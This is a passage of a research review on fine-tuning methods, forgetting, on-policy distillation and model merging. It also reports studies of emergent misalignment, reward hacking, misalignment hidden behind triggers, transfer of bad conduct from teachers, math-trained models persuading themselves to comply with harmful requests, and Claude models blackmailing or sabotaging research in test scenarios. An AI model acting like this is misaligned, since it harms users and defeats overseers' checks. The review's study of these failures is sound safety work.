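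Testing whether distance predicts forgetting required many runs trained to completion, which would have been too expensive with language models. They instead took a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and handwritten digits, and trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so the network could be right in many ways. The KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever training method they used. The size of the weight change explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

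These figures are averages over the starting model's outputs, whereas the 1.39 and 4.6 nats are averages over the new model's. In the digit experiment, averaging over the new model's outputs did almost as well, at 93%. Either measure can be useful to a developer because it requires only prompts from the new task, not a list of the old abilities at risk.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. Across their runs the correlation was 0.52, so a straight line explains only about 27% of the variation. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned the general-knowledge task from Llama's answers, it moved 9.2 nats and lost 11.9 points on other tasks. When it learned from its own correct answers, it moved only 3.0 nats but lost 14.0 points. KL divergence is a useful warning sign, but it can't replace tests of the old abilities.

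The losses from training on a model's own answers also show that the 1.39-nat example is too simple. The example implies that filtering those answers is the gentlest way to train, but Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points after two passes through a fixed set of its own correct answers to the knowledge questions, compared with 0.3 under GRPO. A likely reason is that the example assumes the model learns the full range of its correct answers. The fixed set held at most five for each prompt, and repeated passes push a model towards those exact wordings. When the models instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass, supervised fine-tuning reached the target accuracy with little or no forgetting.

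Both groups tested other explanations. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning preserves old abilities because it also learns from failures. On the chemistry questions, training only on the current model's successes preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO did. A method that used both good and bad answers from outside sources caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Chen's team removed the KL penalty from GRPO and saw little change, except when training Llama models to follow instructions.

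This result contradicts an intuition from the standard mathematics, that reinforcement learning should abandon old behaviour more readily than supervised fine-tuning. Lambert points out that the intuition assumes a policy with a single peak, whereas a language model has many. The intuition comes from the difference in what the two methods penalise. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the divergence of the training answers from the model, which heavily penalises giving low probability to any answer in the data. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the divergence of the model from the best policy, which penalises only what the model itself produces.

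Chen and colleagues illustrated the point with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. A policy with a single curve had to leave the old position to reach the new one, and it lost slightly more of its overlap with the old curve under the reinforcement learning objective (0.70) than under the supervised one (0.64). With reinforcement learning, a policy that already had two curves could move one and leave the other almost untouched, while with the supervised objective it lost 0.12 of the old overlap. When the researchers moved the target much further away, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting. An assistant that already corrects some users is therefore a safer candidate for reinforcement learning than one that needs an entirely new behaviour.

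### Correct examples can still do damage

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three models to estimate the nutrients in a meal from an English description. The average error fell from 35.3 to 16.4, but the models began to treat unrelated text as a meal. A greeting such as "Hello, world!" could get a carbohydrate value. The share of non-food queries that the models recognised as unrelated to food fell from an average of 98.8% to 22.6%, and for Qwen3-8B it fell from 99.6% to 10.7%. When meals were described in languages other than English, the share of replies in the user's language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%.

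The same team compared 16 published mathematics and coding models with the models their developers had started from. Across these and the nutrition models, general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points.

The lost abilities may still be present in some form. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining or a carefully chosen prompt brought back what a model seemed to have forgotten. Tang and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the original model, which reads the fine-tuned model's answer and writes the final reply. On the nutrition task, this raised recognition of non-food queries to 98.0%, with an error of 18.4, only slightly worse than that of the fine-tuned models alone. Adding the original model requires no training, but every reply needs two models.

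The nutrition data contained only queries about food, which is an obvious gap. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proved that forgetting can also come from the wording of correct examples. In the paper's simplified setting, an answer is one token, and several tokens can have the same meaning, such as "4" and "four". Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both push the model towards the right meaning. But supervised fine-tuning also teaches it the writer's preferred wording, and the model can carry that preference over to prompts where it doesn't belong.

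Suppose the writer rejects every false claim with "That's a myth" but accepts true claims in six different ways. After some training, the assistant might respond to a true claim with "That's a myth" 40% of the time and with each of the six acceptances 10% of the time. It would then accept the claim 60% of the time in total, but its most likely single reply would still be "That's a myth", which is wrong.

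Liang's team proved that supervised fine-tuning can introduce errors on a task the model had mastered when the writer prefers one wording more strongly for one meaning than for the other. Reinforcement learning introduces no errors under the same conditions. The errors from supervised fine-tuning disappear if training continues long enough in small steps. In simulations without sampling noise, the difference between the methods disappeared when the writer used all wordings equally often.

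The proof covers a simple linear model that always picks its most likely token, so it shows that wording can cause forgetting, but not how much wording contributes to forgetting in a large language model. Even so, the developer of the agreeable assistant can easily take the precaution of varying the wording of the corrections as much as that of the agreements.

### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

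A model can keep its old abilities and still fail to apply a new one when the task changes slightly. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which takes in text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but counted as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave directions such as "north" during training but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the new rule each time.

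| Task under the new rule | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation figures measure the accuracy of single steps. Reinforcement learning improved all four results, and supervised fine-tuning made all four worse. The fall to 1.3% may show a rigid habit of answering more than a loss of spatial reasoning, although it looks like the destruction of a skill and Lambert reads it that way. A model that answers "northeast" when only "slightly right" counts would score zero even if it could still work out the right direction. The nutrition models showed a similar habit when they gave every query a nutrient value.

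Chu and colleagues still ran a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, because it made the model's output format stable enough for the later training to work. During reinforcement learning, a checking program gave the model feedback and the model could revise its answer. Allowing more revisions improved generalisation.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that many reported failures of supervised fine-tuning come from short training, poor data or weak models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B, using only solutions with correct final answers. After one pass through the data, the model had improved at mathematics, but its gains in other subjects were small and some scores had fallen, as earlier studies had found. The researchers then continued for eight passes.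 Several scores in other subjects dipped early, recovered and finished above the starting model's. Responses grew much longer during the dip and shortened again as performance recovered, so very long responses may mean that a developer has stopped training too soon.

Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones when the number of updates was the same. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. But 16 passes with a large, constant step size lowered scores on many tests, even in mathematics.

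The quality and form of the solutions also mattered. In this table, LiveCodeBench tests programming and IFEval instruction following.

| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, long checked reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics, checked final solution only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
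| Mathematics, short human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on the short human solutions lowered every score, even in mathematics. A researcher who used only that set would conclude that supervised fine-tuning does not generalise. But training on long reasoning about Countdown improved scores in mathematics, programming and science, although the game involves little beyond arithmetic. Ren and colleagues think the model learned procedures such as checking a result and going back when an approach fails. Smaller models benefited less, and one with 1.7 billion weights gained little or got worse. It may have copied the length of the solutions without learning how to use the steps.

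*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also examines the data as a possible cause. It reports that filtering the examples narrows the generalization gap between the two methods for models that work with both images and text.

Almost all of these results concern skills, but Ren's team found that conduct can change in the opposite direction. On a test of harmful requests, the models complied much more often after training on the long mathematical reasoning. Training on the same problems and final solutions without the reasoning did much less harm. The trained models would begin with a warning, give a reason to comply (for example, that the answer was "for educational purposes") and then provide the harmful details. Such self-persuasion appeared in 67.3% of responses after training with the reasoning, 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before training.

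The researchers suggest that the models had learned to keep trying until they got around an obstacle, and that they treated the refusal as another obstacle. The mathematics data contained no harmful examples, so a filter for harmful content would have removed nothing.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model to behave badly in one narrow task can also make it behave badly in others. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the trained model's output then included malicious advice, deception and claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this misalignment because it conflicts with what developers and users want, and emergent because nobody had trained the model to behave that way outside coding.

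Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, give the details and later results. The training set contained 6,000 programming requests, each answered with flawed code and no comment. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On selected questions unrelated to programming, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before training. For the newer GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. The researchers chose these questions because they reveal the problem, so the misalignment rates do not estimate how often ordinary users would encounter it.

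Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training the model to comply with harmful requests. The model also seemed to stay aligned when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a lesson on security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the examples matters more than the code itself. An assistant that secretly gives users insecure code appears to want to harm them, and the model may learn to be malicious as well as to write insecure code.

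Other narrow datasets have the same effect, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Models trained on them gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. This should concern the agreeable assistant's developer, because examples that cheerfully confirm dangerous medical claims resemble the bad medical advice. A few included carelessly could make the assistant misaligned in other ways, as well as preserve its flattery.

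Stopping training early does not look like an easy remedy. In runs on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, models trained on insecure code began to differ in misalignment from those trained on secure code after about 40 steps, while performance on the coding task was still improving. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found none that gave clearly better alignment for the same fit to the training data. They also found that the model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, so the harm depends partly on the starting model.

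Base models show the effect too, so post-training is not the cause. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites an experiment in which even a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest kind, produced it. The paper also cites work that uses a KL penalty to keep narrow training from changing the model's behaviour elsewhere.

### Reward hacking and inoculation prompting

Reinforcement learning can cause the same kind of spread. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that learned to hack rewards in its production training environments and became misaligned more broadly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the remedies in that study was further training on good behaviour, and that the model was still misaligned in some contexts afterwards. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) investigated the problem at the UK AI Security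 Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and released their code, data and models.

The Anthropic study also used a remedy called inoculation prompting. The developer changes the training prompt so that it asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves that request out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) apply this to coding solutions, some of which pass the supplied tests but fail on other inputs. They add a request to the training prompt for code that works only on the supplied tests. The model can still learn useful programming from these solutions, but it is less likely to cheat when nobody asks it to.

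The loss on a single token suggests why this works. Suppose some otherwise valuable transcripts show an assistant agreeing with false claims. If the model would agree half the time, supervised fine-tuning pushes up the score of the agreeing token with a strength of 0.5. If the prompt says "Agree with the user even when they are wrong", the model might agree 95% of the time, and the push falls to 0.05. Because the instruction already makes the model likely to agree, training should do less to make it agreeable in general. This fits a finding by Wichers and colleagues that the prompts that most strongly produce a behaviour before training also tend to protect best against learning it.

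Anthropic notes in a post on the method that the relationship behind this rule is noisy, which makes it hard to choose a good prompt in advance, and that more passes through the data sometimes weaken the protection. It also mentions work that applied the same idea during reinforcement learning and reduced reward hacking.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to midtraining, before the model sees the harmful examples. After fine-tuning on risky advice, 17% of one inoculated model's answers outside that subject were misaligned, compared with 41% for a similar model without it. Inoculation prompting did about as well outside the subject and better within it, so inoculating earlier had no clear advantage.

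### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

These remedies can hide the problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the usual questions were misaligned. The researchers also asked the same questions but told the model to format each answer as a Python string, which made the prompts resemble the coding examples. With only 20% insecure code in the data, 22.3% of these answers were misaligned.

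Whether a model gives a misaligned answer can also depend on the subject of the question. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, contained poison. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, but never when the user was on a road trip. Its score on a general test of truthfulness did not change.

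Later training on good behaviour did not remove this dependence on context. Models fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when the prompt resembled code. Training on examples that gave a legitimate reason for insecure code had seemed harmless in the 2025 study, but it also made GPT-4.1 misaligned when the test prompt mentioned education.

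Inoculation prompts have the same weakness, because the request can become a trigger. In some experiments, even instructions with the opposite meaning set off the misbehaviour. An assistant inoculated with "Agree with the user even when they are wrong" might become more likely to agree with users' mistakes when a company's system prompt tells it never to agree with a false claim. Training on the model's own outputs and including reasoning in the examples each reduced the problem, but neither eliminated it.

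*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a fix for this. The developer collects the inoculated model's good responses to prompts without the request, then trains the model to give the same responses when the request is included. Dubiński's team still thinks the original remedies are worth using because they often lower the rate of misbehaviour even when a trigger is present.

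### What depends on the algorithm and what on the data

Forgetting depends on the algorithm mostly because the algorithm determines whose answers the model learns from. For the digit task, Shenfeld's team calculated which fully correct labels were closest to the network's original outputs. A network fine-tuned on those labels forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Language models that Chen's team fine-tuned on answers saved from a GRPO run forgot only slightly more than models trained with GRPO itself. A developer can therefore keep the simple loss of supervised fine-tuning and avoid much of the forgetting by having the current model write the examples. On-policy distillation also trains the model on its own answers, and it can restore lost abilities.

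The evidence does not show that either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning is generally better at spreading skills to other tasks. Ren's team compared supervised fine-tuning on long, checked solutions with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, using the same base model, questions and number of updates. Supervised fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests. This does not overturn Chu's result, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO depends heavily on the design of its reward. But Chu's supervised examples lacked long reasoning, which alone may explain much of the disagreement.

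A model's conduct after training depends mainly on what behaviour appears acceptable from the examples or rewards. Misalignment spread after supervised fine-tuning on flawed code, and also after reinforcement learning in which cheating was rewarded. Good conduct can spread too, as it did when Anthropic trained on a small set of difficult advice conversations. Using the current model to write the examples protects its existing skills, but doesn't stop bad conduct from spreading if the filter or reward favours the wrong behaviour.

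For the agreeable assistant, the developer could generate new corrections before each pass, vary their wording and mix in ordinary requests that contain no claim to correct. The tests afterwards should cover instruction following, other languages and harmful requests. Some tests should use the same format and subject as the training prompts, because a model that behaves well in general conversation may still misbehave when a question looks like its training data.

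## On-policy distillation and the merging of specialist models

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a reply and a teacher model scores every token in it. The student learns from its own text, as in reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning gives each reply only a single score. Supervised fine-tuning also provides a target for every token, but in text that someone else wrote.

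The teacher may be a larger model, a specialist, an earlier version of the student, or the student itself with a better prompt. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Cursor trains its coding model Composer 2.5 by adding a hint to the teacher's prompt and teaching the student to behave the same way without the hint. The agreeable assistant's teacher could be the same model with the instruction "Correct false claims before giving advice".

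### A score for every token

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 guide from an AI company, sets out the procedure. The student samples a response, and the training software records the probability it gave each token. The teacher then processes the finished response in one pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each of the same tokens. The advantage of a token is the difference between the logarithms:

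advantage = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

A reinforcement learning update then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. The advantage, averaged over the student's outputs, equals minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. Researchers call this divergence the reverse KL because classical distillation averages over the teacher's outputs instead.

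Suppose the student opens its reply to the knuckle claim with "Yes" 90% of the time and "Actually" 2% of the time, while the teacher would open with "Yes" 5% of the time and "Actually" 60% of the time. "Yes" gets an advantage of −2.9 and "Actually" gets +3.4. If the student matched the teacher exactly, every advantage would be zero and training would stop changing the student.

The teacher's probabilities depend on everything the student has already written, so the penalty tends to fall where the reply went wrong. In an example from Thinking Machines, the student was asked about ice cubes in a hot frying pan and treated the question as arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the misguided phrases. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from the reasoning before it.

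| Method | Source of the training text | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | off-policy: a person or another model | dense: a target for every token |
| Reinforcement learning | on-policy: the model being trained | sparse: one score per response |
| On-policy distillation | on-policy: the model being trained | dense: one score per token |

To measure the benefit of the denser feedback, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached its teacher's level in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. The company estimates that distillation took 50 to 100 times less computation, though the teacher first had to be trained with reinforcement learning. Its explanation is that reinforcement learning is mostly a search for a good strategy,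 while distillation only has to copy the one already found.

### What the method needs

The developer needs a teacher that already behaves the way they want, and access to the probabilities it assigns. The student must also give the desired outputs some probability, because the teacher can score only what the student writes.

In the knuckle example, the update raises the score of "Actually", on average, in proportion to the student's own probability for it. With the figures above, the push is about 0.12, compared with 0.98 in supervised fine-tuning. If the student opened with "Actually" only once in a million replies, the push would be almost zero. Some developers compare the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary instead of only the sampled token. This makes the signal less noisy, but the reverse KL still gives little weight to tokens to which the student assigns a low probability.

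Thinking Machines therefore starts with supervised fine-tuning, which can make new outputs likely enough to sample, and then uses distillation to refine them. In its mathematics experiment, fine-tuning on 400,000 examples brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on AIME 2024. Distillation then raised the score to 70% using about 77,000 prompts. The company estimated that supervised fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million examples to reach 70%.

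### The Qwen3 comparison

The best-known comparison of training compute comes from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen team took a model with 8 billion weights, already fine-tuned on the outputs of larger models, and continued training it on mathematics and code in two ways.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
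| With reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results for about a tenth of the computation. It also raised pass@64 on two years of AIME problems, so the student learned to solve problems it had previously failed in all 64 attempts. The GPU hours do not include training the larger teacher, which Qwen had built anyway. A developer without a suitable teacher would have to add those hours.

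### Restoring what new knowledge damaged

Thinking Machines also used distillation to repair a model. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and still followed instructions well. It started with Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model. It measured knowledge with questions about the documents and instruction following with IFEval.

Further training on the documents alone raised the knowledge score from 18% to 43% but cut the IFEval score from 85% to 45%. The team then mixed in ordinary chat, using prompts from the Tülu 3 data and responses from Qwen3-8B itself. A mixture with 30% chat preserved most of the instruction following, but no proportion preserved all of it. A LoRA adapter learned less from the documents and still caused forgetting.

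The team next took the model trained on the 70–30 mixture and distilled it on the Tülu 3 prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. This stage used none of the company's documents.

| Model | Knowledge of the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

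Distillation recovered most of the lost instruction following, and the knowledge score rose too. The original model had not been trained on the documents, so the student cannot have learned new facts about them from it. More likely, the student became better at answering questions using what it had already learned.

Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own answers is not an equivalent substitute for on-policy distillation as a repair. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered samples, its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. The updates cancel out only on average, so each batch still changes the model a little, and the saved samples no longer match what it writes. In distillation, the student keeps generating new text, and training on that text keeps moving it back towards the fixed teacher.

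The developer of the agreeable assistant could use the same repair if training on corrections damaged other skills. But the repair prompts should contain no mistaken claims, because the earlier assistant agreed with such claims and would teach the student to agree with them again.

### Training specialists and merging them

In 2026 several laboratories adopted distillation as the final step in building their main models. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the recipe Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2-Flash. Each specialist starts as a copy of the same fine-tuned model and goes through its own reinforcement learning run, with rewards suited to its subject. The fine-tuned model then becomes the student. It responds to prompts from every subject, and the matching specialist scores each response.

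*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar process, in which each specialist gets its own supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA ran two rounds of distillation and trained additional teachers from the model that the first round produced. It also used an earlier version of the student as the teacher for areas that no specialist covered.

Laboratories use this method to teach conduct as well as skills. The twelve specialists behind Solar Open 2 include one for safety, one for human preferences and one for abstention (declining to answer when the model does not know). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two teachers, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

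Ma's team used Qwen3-30B-A3B to compare ways of combining skills in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering in one model. The table shows the average share of the specialists' improvement that each method achieved.

| Method | Share of the specialists' gains |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the specialists' weights | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning on one subject after another | 78% |
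| Supervised fine-tuning on the specialists' responses | 82% |
| Adjusted sum of the specialists' weight changes | 86% |
| Joint reinforcement learning on all subjects | 88% |
| On-policy distillation | 94% |

Averaging weights needs no further training, but a plain average of three specialists keeps only a third of each one's change. Developers can scale the changes up:

merged weights = starting weights + Σ c × (specialist's weights − starting weights)

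The result then depends heavily on the coefficients c. The best sum in the experiment recovered all of the gain in instruction following but only 73% of the gain in mathematics. When the model was instead trained on one subject after another, its mathematical ability declined while it was learning software engineering.

Joint reinforcement learning came closest to distillation, and the gap of about six points might not by itself justify distillation's more complicated process. Ma and colleagues also point out that teams can train their specialists at the same time, each with its own algorithm and rewards, and that if one run fails, only that team has to restart. They report that distillation itself needed about 25,000 to 30,000 samples per subject in instruction following and software engineering, compared with 150,000 or more for joint training. But each specialist had already used at least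 150,000 samples, so the whole process did not use less data.

### Uneven merges and unsuitable teachers

The merged model does not always match its teachers. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* gives the merged model's score on BrowseComp, a test of web search, as 45.4, compared with 51.7 for the best teacher. The score for creative writing fell from 90.1 before the merge to 86.2 afterwards, even though the best teacher for that skill was the student itself.

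One cause is response length. *Open-MOPD* (2026) attributes uneven results to summing the loss over all tokens, which gives more influence to subjects with longer responses. If each coding response has 20,000 tokens and each conversational response has 400, an equal number of prompts from each subject gives conversation only about 2% of the training signal. Ma's version avoids this by averaging within each response first, while Beam's averages over all the tokens in a batch. A developer merging a specialist in polite correction with a coding agent should check which average the software uses.

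The student's starting point matters too. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *No Pain, More Gain* that a student with better benchmark scores was not reliably a better starting point. They start with a merge of the teachers' weights and, during distillation, add more of any specialist whose skills the student is failing to recover.

A stronger teacher can make the student worse. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and more capable model. The student scored 51.5% on AIME 2025 with the original specialist and 45.6% with the larger teacher, almost the same as before distillation. With a different version of the loss, training collapsed and the score fell below 1%. The student had started almost five times as far from the larger teacher as from the specialist (a reverse KL per token of 0.19 against 0.04). *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*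 (2026) offers a more specific explanation, that a useful teacher must score the student's correct responses higher than its incorrect ones, which a capable model may fail to do on text unlike its own.

A larger teacher worked for Qwen, probably because the team had first fine-tuned the student on responses from larger models. Hugging Face observes that when specialist models are merged, the teachers are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model.

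### Whether the student needs to write the text

Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, dispute how much of the benefit comes from training on the student's own text. They merged specialists in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, tuned the step size separately for each method, and kept only the specialists' successful responses for supervised fine-tuning. On Qwen3-8B, supervised fine-tuning recovered 98.2% of the specialists' gains in a mixture of subjects and 99.0% in a set of agent tasks. On-policy distillation recovered 97.9% and 99.3%, but used 15 to 23 times as many GPU hours for training. Those hours exclude the time spent generating the specialists' responses, which only has to be done once.

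The researchers also repeated four published comparisons and found a smaller advantage for on-policy distillation in each. When they repeated the *Open-MOPD* comparison, better tuning and filtering raised the score for supervised fine-tuning from 23.8 to 32.1, almost level with distillation at 32.6. They did not repeat Ma's experiment, which used a larger model, so the 82% in that experiment may reflect either weak tuning or a real difference at that size.

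The choice mattered more when the teachers were larger than the student. When the teachers had 8 billion weights and the student had 1.7 billion, supervised fine-tuning recovered 99.3% of the gains on agent tasks, while on-policy distillation recovered only 73.3%. But scores on unrelated tests fell by 14.8 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 3.3 after distillation. This agrees with the earlier evidence that on-policy data protects old abilities, and it is a reason to choose distillation when those abilities matter most. When the specialists were trained from the same starting point as the student, well-tuned supervised fine-tuning is a sensible first attempt.

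### When self-distillation forgets more

On-policy data does not guarantee that a model keeps its abilities. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, studied SDPO, in which a model acts as its own teacher, with extra information such as feedback or a correct solution in the teacher's prompt. They compared SDPO with GRPO by training a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn.

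SDPO learned faster at first, raising the mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO reached 44.7%. But after training on all four subjects, the SDPO model's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. Its scores in logic and general knowledge were also below the starting model's, whereas the GRPO model finished above the starting model in every category. Another version, which moved the teacher's weights 5% towards the student's at every step, collapsed during the sequence.

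The cause is what the student is trained towards. GRPO rewards any successful response, so the student can keep its own way of succeeding. A teacher that has seen a particular solution also favours that solution's wording, layout and order of steps. If the teacher's prompt contains one rare correction of the knuckle claim, for example, the student can move much further from the original model than it needs to, even though it writes every training response itself. Wang and colleagues derived an exact formula for this excess distance and measured larger changes in the model's weights and responses under SDPO than under GRPO.

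Freezing the teacher and refreshing it occasionally, instead of updating it constantly, raised the average score after mathematics training from 65.3 to 71.8. Combining the trained weights with the original ones restored some ability in logic but lost some of the gain in mathematics.

These results are compatible with the company-assistant experiment. Thinking Machines used the original model to teach the behaviour that training had damaged, whereas SDPO's teacher concentrated on each new subject and nothing in the training protected the old ones. NVIDIA addresses this lack of protection by using an earlier version of the student for areas not otherwise covered.

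### The teacher's faults

Thinking Machines describes the reverse KL as "unhackable", because a student can get a good score only by writing text that the teacher rates as likely. The reward therefore matches the teacher's probabilities, but those probabilities can favour bad responses. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a Qwen3-4B teacher that gave overlong, repetitive responses higher scores than other responses. The student learned to produce them without learning to reason as the teacher did.

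A student can pick up a teacher's misaligned behaviour even when the training prompts are harmless. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on narrow sets of bad responses about medicine or sport. These copies then served as teachers for students that started from the original model, using prompts unrelated to the bad examples. The teachers gave misaligned responses 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The students' rate was 67.2% after on-policy distillation and 57.6% after supervised fine-tuning on the teachers' responses, filtered to remove misconduct.

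The students in the distillation runs became misaligned without seeing any text written by their teachers. Removing misaligned student responses before each update did not prevent this, so the teacher was doing more than reinforcing bad replies that the student already produced. The probabilities it assigned to ordinary words were enough to change the student's behaviour. The choice of prompts affected how much misalignment transferred, and with mathematics problems the rate after distillation was only 24.5%. Distillation from a well-behaved teacher brought misaligned students close to the original model's behaviour.

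A developer therefore has to test how the teacher behaves as well as inspect the data. For the agreeable assistant, the developer would test every specialist on mistaken claims before the merge, including those for coding and search. Each prompt usually goes to one teacher, so if a user asks for help fixing a program but has a false belief about the programming language, the request would go to the coding specialist, which may never have learned to correct users. The developer could instead send such prompts to the specialist trained to correct users, but it may be the weaker programmer. Teaching the coding specialist to correct false claims before merging the models would avoid this trade-off.

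## Changing the base model by retraining or continued pretraining

Every method so far starts from a finished base model, but a developer can also change the base model itself. The most thorough way is to pretrain a new model from scratch on altered data. Altering only the midtraining data takes less compute, and continuing to pretrain a finished base model on some new documents takes the least. In each case, the developer specifies the behaviour by choosing the training text.

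The agreeable assistant's post-training might include thousands of examples of correcting medical myths but none in which an agent finds a wrong figure in its manager's instructions. What the model does in that case may depend on how its pretraining text portrays AIs.

### What a model falls back on

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude Opus 4's blackmail. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, bad habits might have spread from training on other tasks, or the safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with expectations from pretraining. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible, partly because further reinforcement learning reduced the misconduct instead of increasing it.

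Changing the AI's name in a test scenario supported this conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the AI had another name than when it was called Claude. The researchers think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. Safety training had shaped the character called Claude, but had done less to change what the model expected of AIs in general, much of which probably came from science fiction.

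The team then trained the base model on 14 million tokens of new fiction about AIs that behave well, followed by a generic set of chats. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less often than one trained on the chats alone, even though none of the stories was written to resemble the tests.

### Pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They built four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, designed to differ only in their training data about AI. They pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained it on another 50 billion. The first model received this text unchanged. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. The third and fourth received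 the unchanged text plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of the data. These documents showed AIs behaving badly in the third model's data and well in the fourth's.

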